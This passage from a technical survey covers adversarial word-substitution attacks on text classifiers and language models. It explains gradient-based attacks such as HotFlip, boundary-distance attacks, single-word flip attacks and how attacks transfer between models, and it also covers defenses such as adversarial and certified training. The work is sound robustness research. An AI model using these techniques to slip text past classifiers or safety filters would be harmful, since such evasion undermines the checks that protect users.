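Berger and colleagues found that replacement words far from the original fooled a classifier more often than close ones, but that a greedy search through the same candidate words worked much better than always choosing the farthest. Distance therefore only partly explains which substitutions change the prediction. The direction in which a replacement moves the embedding also matters, because two words equally far from the original can push the classifier's output in opposite directions.

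### The first-order estimate

Hold every word of a text fixed except one, and treat the classifier's loss $L$ as a function of the embedding $e$ at that position. The loss is $-\log P(\text{correct label})$, so it rises as the classifier moves towards an error. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the original embedding $e(w)$, and let $\delta = e(w') - e(w)$ be the step to the replacement. The Taylor expansion of the loss is

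$$L(e(w)+\delta) = L(e(w)) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes along the way. Dropping the term with $H$ and everything after it leaves the first-order estimate $\Delta L \approx g \cdot \delta$, which is the formula behind HotFlip.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) initially used this estimate to attack a classifier that reads single characters. It takes derivatives with respect to one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. A swap turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimate is the derivative for the new token minus the derivative for the old one. The derivative for token $v$ equals $g \cdot e(v)$, so the one-hot and embedding versions of the estimate are identical. For attacks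 on whole words, *HotFlip* adds constraints to preserve the meaning. *OutFlip* (2021) describes these constraints as requiring the two words to have a minimum similarity and the same part of speech.

Take a two-dimensional example in which the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and there are three candidate words.

| Step to the new word | Length | Cosine with the gradient | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
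| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | −0.14 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 |
| (−0.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | −0.71 | −1.0 − 1.5 = −2.5 |

According to the estimate, the substitute farthest from the original word is the least harmful. It would make the classifier more confident of the correct label, while the word at half that distance would make it much less confident.

Direction matters even more in 768 dimensions, where a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The estimated effect of a random step of length 1.4 is therefore usually below 0.1 times the length of the gradient. A step of 0.9 with a cosine of 0.3 has an estimated effect of 0.27 times that length. (The steps between real words are not random directions, because BERT's table is anisotropic, so these figures only indicate the scale.)

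The estimate also takes little compute. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and each candidate then needs one dot product. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) notes that the old embedding does not affect the ranking of candidates at a given position, so an attack can leave it out. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) scores every candidate at every position with a single matrix multiplication, although it looks for the swap that lowers the loss most.

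### Where the estimate fails

The first-order term grows in proportion to the length of the step, while the second-order term, which the estimate omits, grows with its square. In the example above, suppose that the loss curves downwards along the second candidate's direction, with a second derivative of −4. The squared length of that step is 0.68, so the omitted term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-4) \times 0.68 = -1.36$, which cancels nearly all of the predicted increase of 1.4. For a step one tenth as long, the estimate is 0.14 and the omitted term is only −0.014. An estimate that works well for the small perturbations of adversarial training can therefore be badly wrong for a word swap. Conti and colleagues found that the shift from even a nearest-neighbour swap grows through most of BERT's layers, so a small error at the input may not stay small.

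A second error comes from the loss function. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. Its score for the correct label is then about 4.6 higher than its score for the wrong one, and the predicted label changes when this margin reaches zero. By then the loss has risen by 0.68. But the loss is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of only 0.01 per unit of margin, so a straight-line estimate of the rise is 0.046, about a fifteenth of the true value. This error scales the estimates for all words equally, so it does not change their order. An attack can therefore use the estimates to rank words even when they are too inaccurate to predict whether the label will change.

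Curvature inside the network affects the order of the candidates. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* warns that the approximation may be loose for this reason, so it keeps the 50 best candidates at each position and runs each one through the model.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, change the starting point instead. They put [MASK] in the position to be attacked, compute the classifier's probability for the correct label $y$, and estimate the effect of moving from [MASK] to the new word:

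$$\log P(y \mid x_{i \to w'}) \approx \log P(y \mid x_{i \to \text{[MASK]}}) + \nabla_{e(\text{[MASK]})} \log P(y \mid x_{i \to \text{[MASK]}}) \cdot \bigl(e(w') - e(\text{[MASK]})\bigr)$$

Here $x_{i \to v}$ is the text with $v$ in position $i$. Given the same computing time, this version found more of the successful single-word swaps than an expansion around the original word did. A likely reason is that it computes the effect of removing the original word exactly and approximates only the effect of adding the new one. It needs a separate pass through the network for every position, while the expansion around the original word needs one for the whole text.

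### Distance to the decision boundary

A substitution changes the predicted label when it moves the text across the decision boundary, the surface on which two labels are equally probable. A substitution can raise the loss without moving the text that far. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, choose replacement words by how far they move a text towards this surface.

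The classifier consists of an encoder, which turns the whole text into one vector $v$, and final layers, which turn $v$ into a label. Each round of the attack has four steps.

1. Pick the word whose replacement by an unknown-word token lowers the probability of the correct label most.
2. Find the point $b$ on the boundary that is nearest to $v$, using DeepFool, an algorithm from image recognition.
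3. Put each WordNet synonym of the chosen word into the text and run the encoder, which gives a new vector $v_m$ for synonym $m$.
4. Keep the synonym that moves the text farthest in the direction of $b$, provided that it moves the text towards $b$ at all.

DeepFool treats the boundary as flat near the current point. If $m(v)$ now denotes the correct label's score minus its closest rival's, the nearest point on a flat boundary is

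$$b = v - \frac{m(v)}{\lVert \nabla m(v) \rVert^2}\, \nabla m(v)$$

DeepFool moves to this point, recomputes the gradient and repeats until it reaches the real boundary. The attack then scores each synonym by the projection

$$z_m = (v_m - v) \cdot \frac{b - v}{\lVert b - v \rVert}$$

If the boundary is flat, a swap changes the label exactly when $z_m$, the distance it moves the text vector toward the boundary, exceeds $\lVert b - v \rVert$, the vector's original distance from the boundary. HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap, whereas this analysis uses the encoder to compute the movement exactly and approximates only the boundary.

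Some of Meng and Wattenhofer's examples show how much these quantities vary between near-synonyms. The classifier is an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. The distances below are from the text vector to the boundary, and a negative number means the text has crossed it.

| Swap | Distance before | Distance after | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| boredom → ennui | 0.80 | 0.56 | 84.2% → 76.6% |
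| great → smashing | 1.56 | 0.01 | 96.4% → 50.1% |
| killer → slayer | 1.59 | −1.60 | 98.2% → 1.6% |
| tedious → wordy | 2.45 | −1.89 | 99.4% → 40.2% |

The "wordy" substitution moved its text 18 times as far towards the decision boundary as the "ennui" substitution did. It also changed the label of the text that had started farthest from the boundary, so the classifier's initial confidence did little to prevent the change. The "smashing" substitution left its review just short of the boundary. Replacing "definitely" with "unquestionably" in the same review then moved it about half as far but changed the label, so the substitution that changes a label is not necessarily the one that moves the text farthest.

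Meng and Wattenhofer compared their attack with PWWS, which also takes its candidates from WordNet but selects them by how much they lower the probability. They ran the comparison on the LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short word patterns.

| Dataset and model | Boundary attack, success | Words replaced | PWWS, success | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, CNN | 96.1% | 3.2% | 89.0% | 3.6% |
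| IMDb, LSTM | 99.1% | 3.0% | 84.1% | 3.8% |
| AG News, CNN | 86.5% | 16.3% | 86.0% | 10.0% |
| AG News, LSTM | 87.1% | 14.9% | 79.9% | 15.3% |

The boundary attack did better than PWWS in three of the four cases. Against the CNN on AG News, it succeeded about as often but needed many more replacements. PWWS also swaps names and ran on only 1,000 texts per dataset because it was slow, so the selection rule isn't the only difference between the two sets of results.

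Crowdworkers correctly labeled 92% of the original film reviews and 90% of the attacked ones, but on AG News their accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. They rated the similarity of attacked news items to the originals at 3.29 out of 5, compared with 4.96 for pairs of identical texts. WordNet synonyms evidently changed the meaning here too.

Neither of these classifiers is a masked language model, but Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) adapt the idea to BERT in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*. They take the direction from the gradient of the loss at the text vector instead of using DeepFool. The candidates come from BERT's predictions and must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the counter-fitted space. They still choose the word with the largest projection onto the gradient direction,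 and the attack is fast enough to run during training.

### Gradient-chosen and random tokens at the same position

A test of direction needs a control that puts other words in the same position. If those words do the same damage, the choice of word does not explain the damage. Chan, Liu and colleagues ran such a control in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), using four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, a more recent family of language models.

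The experiment used 300 Wikipedia passages, with 5% or 30% of the token positions chosen at random. At each position, a HotFlip-style attack listed the 50 tokens with the highest first-order estimates of the increase in loss, tried each one on the model, and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did. For every swap the attack made, the control put a random vocabulary token in the same position. The table gives the average loss per token, which is 3.92 for GPT-2 on unaltered text.

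| Model | 5%, gradient | 5%, random | 30%, gradient | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The gradient-chosen tokens did more damage than random tokens in all six models. In GPT-2, they also changed the internal vectors more. But random tokens had much of the same effect. At 30% substitution, they raised GPT-2's loss by 4.60, about 65% of the 7.11 increase from gradient-chosen tokens.

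The control replaces tokens at the same positions as the attack, but it draws one random token for each, whereas the attack tries 50 and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. Chan and colleagues also varied how many tokens the attack could try. When it could try only the token with the highest estimate, GPT-2's loss at 30% was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. When it could try 100, the loss reached 11.65. The 8.91 somewhat understates the value of the gradient, because the attack keeps the original token whenever its only candidate fails to raise the loss. Still, much of the attack's advantage seems to come from trying candidates on the model. A control that tried 50 random tokens at each position would show how much the gradient adds, but the study did not include one.

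In the same study, substitutes closer in meaning to the original words led to a much lower loss. Replacing 30% of the words with WordNet synonyms gave GPT-2 a loss of 5.43, compared with 8.57 for random tokens at the same rate. However, some of the loss may come from the inserted tokens being improbable themselves, as well as from the harm they do to predictions elsewhere.

GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 are left-to-right models, not masked language models, so a substituted token can affect only what comes after it, whereas in BERT it affects every position. Their loss also measures how well they predict running text, not how well they predict a label. No published study appears to have run the same paired control on BERT or a similar model.

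### The power of a single word

The closest evidence for BERT comes from Xu and colleagues, who tried every word in the vocabulary at every position. They define a word's flip capability as the share of correctly classified texts that the word can make the classifier get wrong when it replaces one word:

$$\kappa(w) = \frac{|\{\, x \in D^+ : F(x_{i \to w}) \neq y \text{ for at least one position } i \,\}|}{|D^+|}$$

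$D^+$ is the set of texts that the classifier $F$ gets right, and $y$ is the correct label of $x$. A classifier's robustness $\rho$ is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no position works. It follows that

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

so $1-\rho$ is the average flip capability over the vocabulary $V$. Exact values for a BERT-base classifier took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for film reviews.

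| Flip capability | AG News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all words | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Exceeded or equalled by 95% of words | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Top 0.1% of words | Up to 38.7% | Up to 49.4% |

The average in the first row is a kind of random-word baseline. A word drawn at random from the vocabulary can change the label of about one news item in eleven if the attacker can choose where to put it. It would succeed less often at a random position.

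Almost every word has some flip capability, and most words are close to the average. The top 0.1% consists of only about 30 words, and the strongest of them flip three to four times as many texts as an average word. The high minimum could be explained by texts that depend on a single word. If a review is positive only because of "wonderful", removing that word could change the label whatever replaces it, so the distance and direction of the new word would matter little. Xu and colleagues did not separate the effect of removing a word from the effect of adding one. A simple way to do this would be to replace each word with [MASK] in turn and count the changed labels.

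These figures also don't account for whether a substitution changes the text's meaning. Replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" may make a positive review negative, in which case the classifier should change its answer. Some of the strongest words probably rank so high because of swaps like this. Other changes seem to cause real mistakes. For example, inserting "online" into business news repeatedly made classifiers label it as technology news.

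Xu and colleagues built an attack, SP-Attack, from the 50 words with the highest estimated flip capability. It changes only one word and favors fluent results that a sentence encoder scores as similar to the original. Against BERT, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News items and 93.5% of film reviews, compared with 65.2% and 72.4% for TextFooler, which may change many words. Human judges found that 87% and 93% of SP-Attack's texts kept their original label, compared with 80% and 69% of TextFooler's. These 50 words are enough to mislead BERT on most texts because different words work on different texts. Chiang and Lee's tests suggest that the sentence encoder's minimum cosine of 0.8 rules out few substitutions.

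### Training on random and harmful swaps

Training can test this explanation more directly. If changes along certain directions in the embedding space cause the errors, training the classifier to be less sensitive to those changes should prevent the errors.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of continuing BERT's training. One replaced a random word in each text with a random vocabulary word. The other, SP-Defense, used the first-order estimate to find the most harmful swap for half the texts in each batch. The table also includes A2T, the method from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, which runs a fast gradient-based attack during training.

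| Training | AG News, accuracy | AG News, SP-Attack success | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, SP-Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7% | 82.7% | 87.7% | 93.5% |
| Random swaps | 92.0% | 66.2% | 87.5% | 84.2% |
| A2T | 93.4% | 62.7% | 88.3% | 69.3% |
| SP-Defense | 94.3% | 33.7% | 87.5% | 61.8% |

SP-Defense reduced the attack's success much more than training with random swaps did, with almost no loss of accuracy. The difference was much smaller in the estimated average flip capability on AG News test items, which fell from 9.9% to 6.9% with random swaps and to 5.9% with SP-Defense. Training with random swaps thus protects nearly as well against the average word, but the words best able to flip predictions keep much of that ability.

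This supports the view that direction matters, but SP-Defense also trains on some random swaps and on words typical of other labels, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the gradient alone. The defense did not help in every case. On film reviews, attacks on DistilBERT succeeded 73.4% of the time after SP-Defense and 73.2% before it, although training on random swaps raised the rate to 92.2%.

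### Certified training over sets of allowed words

Training on examples of word swaps covers only the swaps included. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) train classifiers to give the correct answer for every combination of allowed substitutions, and prove for individual texts that they do. Each word can have up to eight replacements, all near neighbours in the counter-fitted space. At test time, they also use a language model to exclude replacements that make the text much less plausible. The median IMDb film review has $10^{31}$ allowed versions, too many to check one by one.

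Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces the separate points with a region. For each coordinate of a word's vector, it records the lowest and highest value among the allowed words. Together these limits form a box that contains all the words. The method then works out how low and how high each later value in the network can go. For a score $a \cdot x + c$ and limits $l_j \leq x_j \leq u_j$, the highest possible value is

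$$\sum_j \max(a_j l_j,\; a_j u_j) + c$$

and similar rules cover the other operations. At the output, this gives an upper limit $L_{\max}$ on the loss over the whole box. If the correct label wins even in the worst case, no allowed combination can change the prediction.

The box also contains points that correspond to no word. Suppose that a word and its only substitute lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and that the score is the sum of the two coordinates. Both words score 1, but the box includes $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so the method can prove only that the score lies between 0 and 2. This imprecision accumulates from layer to layer. A classifier may therefore be safe on a text even when the method cannot prove it. Points that correspond to no word can also be much more damaging than words. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) had to swap about eight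 tokens to control one output token of a small next-token model, but needed only about 1/24 of a token's vector when he could change it freely.

Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the worst case,

$$(1-\beta)\, L + \beta\, L_{\max}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the worst case counts. Jia and colleagues compared this with standard training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered versions of each text. The first and third columns of results give accuracy under a genetic attack, which may overlook some harmful combinations. The other two give the share of texts for which the method can prove a correct answer. True accuracy against all allowed combinations lies between the two figures.

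| Training | IMDb (CNN), under attack | IMDb, proven | SNLI (bag of words), under attack | SNLI, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Constraining the output around each word greatly reduces the errors caused by substitutions, but it also lowers accuracy on unaltered text, from 89% to 81% on IMDb and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The method is therefore worthwhile only if attacks are a real concern. Each pass through the training data also takes two to four times as long. The certified CNN reached only 86% accuracy on its own training texts, and Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the lost accuracy.

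The attacks that still succeeded against the certified classifier were mostly on texts near the decision boundary. Before the attack, it was more than 70% confident of the correct label in 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the standard classifier. Attacks on the certified classifier also no longer succeeded by changing many words. They worked with a couple of swaps or not at all, which suggests that certified training prevents small effects from adding up.

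Part of the improvement comes from changes in the distances between word vectors. The classifiers start from GloVe vectors and pass each one through a trainable layer. Certified training made the boxes around the resulting vectors smaller. When Jia and colleagues computed the boxes from the original GloVe vectors, they could prove the classifier correct on at most 52.2% of the development texts. Because training changes both the distances between allowed words and the classifier's response to them, the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

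Merging all neighbouring words into one point would remove most of the meaning along with the problem, because neighbours have neighbours of their own. When Jia and colleagues linked these chains, 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into a single group that included both "good" and "bad". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours at all. Distance alone cannot determine which words a classifier should treat alike, because the classifier has to ignore some substitutions between nearby words and respond to others.

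Jia and colleagues did not test a masked language model. There is evidence that training helps BERT, but it comes without proofs of this kind. Hauser and colleagues reduced errors by training on complete word swaps, as did Formento and colleagues with SemRoDe. Meng, Dong and colleagues trained BERT without labels to give original and attacked texts similar vectors. This made it more robust to four attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, and combining this method with adversarial training worked better than adversarial training alone. All of these results depend on the attacks tested, and a new attack could find swaps that the training missed.

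*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) study guarantees using growth bounds, which limit how much a network's output can change when its input does. *CluCERT* (2025) extends certification to large language models through smoothing, which combines the answers to many randomly altered copies of a text. If one answer leads by a wide enough margin, changing a few words of the original cannot change the combined answer, because the copies of the old and new texts overlap heavily. *CluCERT* uses 1,000 altered copies per text and reports the share of texts whose answer is certain to stay the same under a given number of substitutions. The guarantee applies only to the combined answer, so the language model can still be wrong when run once on the same text.

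## How often word substitutions transfer between models

A word substitution that changes one classifier's prediction may have little effect on another. In the largest measurement of how word substitutions transfer, Yuan and colleagues tested 63 classifiers against each other. Sixty were CNNs, LSTMs or bidirectional LSTMs (which read a text in both directions), with one to six layers. Some of these took whole words as input, starting from random, GloVe, word2vec or fastText vectors. Others took single characters, and a third group combined words and characters through ELMo, an earlier pre-trained model. The other three classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which the study groups as the BERT family.

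Yuan and colleagues generated the texts with two attacks, PWWS and the Genetic attack. Both took candidate words from WordNet and had to keep the original word's part of speech. The researchers left out BERT-Attack and BAE because neither guarantees that a replacement is a synonym. They also switched off the language model that normally filters the Genetic attack's candidates, since it would have removed 65% of them on average. On each of two datasets, AG News and film reviews, they took 500 successful attacks per source model and tried them on the other models. The table gives the transfer rates on AG News under PWWS, averaged over all pairs of models in the two groups.

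| Source of the texts | Target: LSTM | Target: bidirectional LSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Even within a group, more than half of the successful attacks failed on the other model. The averages also combine targets with different transfer rates. Texts made against a two-layer LSTM with word2vec vectors fooled BERT 12% of the time, RoBERTa 17% and ALBERT 19%.

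### Why the direction matters

Texts that fool the BERT family also fool LSTMs 35.7% of the time, but the rate in the other direction is only 19.0%. One reason is that the BERT family is harder to fool with text transferred from any model. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to its pre-training, its tokenization into word pieces, and predictions that depend on more of the words in a text.

Their base rate is meant to remove this kind of difference between targets. In their hypothetical example, 90% of the texts made against one training run of model A fool a second training run of A, while the figure for model B is 60%. Texts made against model C fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. C's texts fool A more often, but their rate is 20 points below A's base rate and only 10 points below B's.

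The within-group rates in the table allow a rough version of this correction. LSTMs misclassify 44.8% of the texts made against LSTMs and 35.7% of those made against the BERT family, a gap of 9.1 points. For the BERT family as the target, the gap is 39.6 − 19.0 = 20.6 points. The asymmetry therefore doesn't come only from LSTMs being fragile. (Within-group averages mix different models, so they are not true base rates.)

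The attack's stopping rule may contribute. PWWS stops changing words once the source model changes its label, so attacks on a source model that is harder to fool should change more words per text. Some of the extra changes could also fool an easier target. Yuan and colleagues don't report the number of changed words by source model, so this is a conjecture.

### Tokenization, architecture, embeddings and size

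Yuan and colleagues compared the factors by varying one property of the source model at a time and keeping the others the same as the target's. The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate fell below the target's base rate for each change.

| Property that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, Genetic | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
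| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns. For example, in the pairwise results, texts made against a four-layer CNN with word2vec vectors fooled a separately trained copy of the same network 67% of the time. The rate was 58% to 69% for CNNs with a different number of layers, and 51% to 69% for four-layer CNNs with other word vectors. It fell to 41% for a bidirectional LSTM with the same depth and vectors, and to 22% for a four-layer character-level CNN. No base rate has been subtracted from these figures.

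Under the Genetic attack, however, the source model's properties made little difference. Architecture and word embeddings are only 0.3 points apart on AG News, and the study gives no margins of error. A small gap could mean either that the texts transferred well to every model or that they transferred poorly even between two training runs of the same model.

Character-based models were the least effective sources, with an average transfer rate of 26.8% on AG News under PWWS. They were also hard to fool as targets, with an average rate of 26.3%, though the BERT family was harder to fool at 21.0%. Texts made against the BERT family fooled character-based models 32.8% of the time, compared with 21% to 22% for texts made against word-based models.

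The clearest evidence that tokenization affects transfer comes from networks that differ only in whether they read words or characters. This evidence applies less to BERT, which differs from an LSTM in tokenization, architecture and pre-training. The study also does not compare otherwise identical models that split words into different pieces.

### The same text in different pieces

Newer work isolates the effect of tokenization by leaving the text unchanged and altering only how it is split into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits a word in one fixed way, but other sequences of tokens from its vocabulary can spell the same word. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which might be a single token, the four pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or ten separate letters.

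After Llama-1b, a small next-token model, was fine-tuned on puzzles such as counting the letters in a word, splitting words in unfamiliar ways reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. These puzzles are unusually sensitive to how words are split, and the effect was smaller on ordinary questions. Heavy random splitting lowered the accuracy of Llama-8b, a larger model given ten solved examples and no extra training, by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points on six general multiple-choice tests. Fine-tuning Llama-1b on randomly varied splits kept its accuracy on the puzzles nearly constant.

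These results make the tokenization finding more plausible. If a model's answer can change when the same words are split into different pieces, one substitution can have different effects on two models that split the new word differently. But Steger and colleagues gave each model splits it had not been trained on, whereas RoBERTa was trained on its own tokenizer's splits. They also measured robustness rather than transfer. A direct test would be to train two copies of one classifier that differ only in their tokenizers and try each one's adversarial texts on the other.

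### Ensembles as the source

An attacker can also build texts against several models at once. Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores of all the models in an ensemble and attacked the average. To choose the members, they used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combined good ensembles, sometimes swapped a model at random, and kept the sets with the highest value of

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \; \max_{s \in S,\, s \neq t} \; \min_{a \in A} \; r(s,t,a)$$

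where $S$ is the ensemble, $T$ the pool of target models, $A$ the set of attacks and $r(s,t,a)$ the transfer rate from $s$ to $t$ under attack $a$. For each target, the formula takes each member's lower rate across the attacks and counts only the best member. It thus favours ensembles whose members cover different targets, and the algorithm can compute it from pairwise rates without running an attack on every possible ensemble.

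Substitutions generated from ensembles transferred better than those from single models. In some cases their transfer rate exceeded the average base rate, so an ensemble of other models was a better source than a separately trained copy of the target. The algorithm's ensembles usually did better than a senior researcher's, especially when they were small, and the gains shrank beyond six models. All four of the algorithm's six-model ensembles (one for each attack and dataset) included RoBERTa, and none included BERT or ALBERT.

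Yuan and colleagues then used a six-model ensemble to derive replacement rules that need no model at the time of the attack. They tried every allowed replacement in every training text and recorded how the ensemble's scores changed. A rule consists of a correct label $y$, a word $w$ and a replacement $w'$, and its strength is the average

$$h(y, w \to w') = \operatorname{mean}\Bigl[\, g_y(x) - g_y(x') + \sum_{z \neq y} \bigl(g_z(x') - g_z(x)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

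over the training texts with label $y$ that contain $w$. Here $x'$ is the text $x$ after the replacement, and $g_z$ is the ensemble's score for label $z$. The attacker applies the strongest rule that fits a new text, then the next strongest, until a set share of the words has changed. The rules for positive film reviews include replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" and "average" with "mediocre".

The table compares the rules with direct attacks that could query each target. All three methods could change up to 30% of the words.

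| Dataset and targets | Rules, no queries | PWWS, with queries | Genetic, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| Film reviews, all 63 models | 87.7% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 58.3% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On AG News the rules matched PWWS, which needed about 176 queries per text. The 63 targets include the six models used to derive the rules, but this can have raised the average only slightly. The researchers also derived rules for SNLI and tested them on three models not used to derive them, including XLNet, a pre-trained model related to BERT. These rules succeeded 68% to 74% of the time, roughly as often as TextFooler did with about 24 queries per text. Simpler rules based only on associations between words and labels in the training data succeeded 39.6% of the time across all models on AG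 News and 79.0% on film reviews.

*SEP-Attack* criticises fixed rules for ignoring differences in meaning between texts, and plain ensembles for weighting every member equally. Its method draws many sets of random weights for the ensemble members and keeps a varied selection. For each set, it changes more words than the limit allows, then undoes the least useful changes. It then picks the $K$ candidates most likely to transfer and counts the attack as successful if any of them fools the target, which makes its success rates higher than rates for a single text. For example, if five candidates each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 67% of the time.

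### Classification and inference

*BERT-ATTACK* reports that its adversarial texts transferred better between models that judge whether one sentence follows from another than between sentiment classifiers. It measures transfer by the target model's accuracy on these texts, so lower accuracy means more transfer. The table also includes each target's accuracy on unaltered text. ESIM is a natural language inference model built on LSTMs.

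| Task | Source | Target | Unaltered | Transferred | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | LSTM | BERT-base | 90.9% | 83% | 8 |
| IMDb | BERT-base | LSTM | 89.8% | 78% | 12 |
| IMDb | BERT-base | BERT-large | 98.2% | 86% | 12 |
| IMDb | BERT-large | BERT-base | 90.9% | 71% | 20 |
| MNLI | ESIM | BERT-base | 85.1% | 60% | 25 |
| MNLI | BERT-base | ESIM | 76.2% | 59% | 17 |
| MNLI | BERT-base | BERT-large | 86.4% | 43% | 43 |
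| MNLI | BERT-large | BERT-base | 85.1% | 45% | 40 |

ESIM got 41% of the transferred texts wrong, but it already got about 24% of the unaltered texts wrong. The finding still holds after accounting for these existing errors, because accuracy fell more for MNLI than for IMDb in most cases.

Changes in meaning are harder to rule out. BERT-Attack's substitutions misled human judges much more often on MNLI than on IMDb. If a substitution changes the correct label, two good models should both change their predictions, and this would count as a transfer. At least part of the stronger transfer on MNLI may therefore come from texts whose correct label changed.

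### Gradient-based attacks

Two attacks from 2021 use gradients from one transformer to fool another. Their headline figures look much higher than Yuan and colleagues' transfer rates, mainly because both attacks query the target model repeatedly.

GBDA, the attack introduced by Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, doesn't search for a single altered text. It gives each position a probability distribution $\pi_i$ over the whole vocabulary and feeds the source model a weighted average of the input embeddings,

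$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{v \in V} \pi_i(v)\, e(v)$$

so the search can move smoothly through points between words. The loss rewards errors by the source model and penalises texts that are not fluent or that differ too much from the original. Afterwards, the attacker draws complete texts from the distributions.

For the transfer test, Guo and colleagues fitted the distributions on GPT-2, sampled up to 1,000 texts for each original, and tested them one by one on the target model until it misclassified one. On AG News, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, RoBERTa's from 94.7% to 10.7% and ALBERT's from 94.7% to 7.5%. The attack also worked when the source and target models were trained on different reviews. Distributions fitted to GPT-2 on IMDb lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp from 97.3% to 26.1%.

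These results show that some texts drawn using the source model fool the target, but not how often the first draw would. With 1,000 independent draws, success would be almost certain even if each draw had only a 1% chance. Against BERT on AG News, the attack used an average of 107 queries per text. If that average includes the 8.8% of texts that used up all 1,000 draws, the others averaged about 20.

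Some of GBDA's word substitutions also change the correct answer. In one MNLI pair, the attack changed "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" to "There is varying assigned value". The premise mentions official criteria for such values, so it contradicts the original sentence but arguably entails the altered one. The model's answer after the change was entailment.

*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents T-PGD, an attack that allows a direct comparison between repeated queries and a single attempt. T-PGD moves the input embeddings of a BERT classifier in small steps along the gradient. After each step, BERT's masked-language-model output layer turns the vectors back into words. If the new text is closer in meaning to the original than any earlier candidate, the attack tests it on the target model.

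When T-PGD could query RoBERTa, it fooled the model on 94.8% of SST-2's film-review sentences. Part of this success comes from the number of attempts, since using random noise in place of the gradient still gave a success rate of 56.6%, although the texts were less similar to the originals. The rates were much lower when the researchers generated the texts by attacking BERT and then tested them on RoBERTa.

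| Attack on BERT, tried on RoBERTa | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 11.0% |
| TextFooler | 18.0% |
| PWWS | 28.2% |
| SememePSO | 44.7% |
| T-PGD | 45.3% |

The choice of attack can change the transfer rate fourfold for the same pair of models. T-PGD's small lead over SememePSO could easily be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 sentences, so it doesn't show that gradients improve transfer.

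In the same study, three human judges gave the original label to 92% of unaltered sentences, 68% of those altered by T-PGD and 48% of those altered by BERT-Attack, which is about what guessing between two labels would give. Damage to a sentence's meaning can inflate the transfer rate, but it evidently doesn't always do so, since BERT-Attack had the lowest rate.

### What inflates a transfer rate

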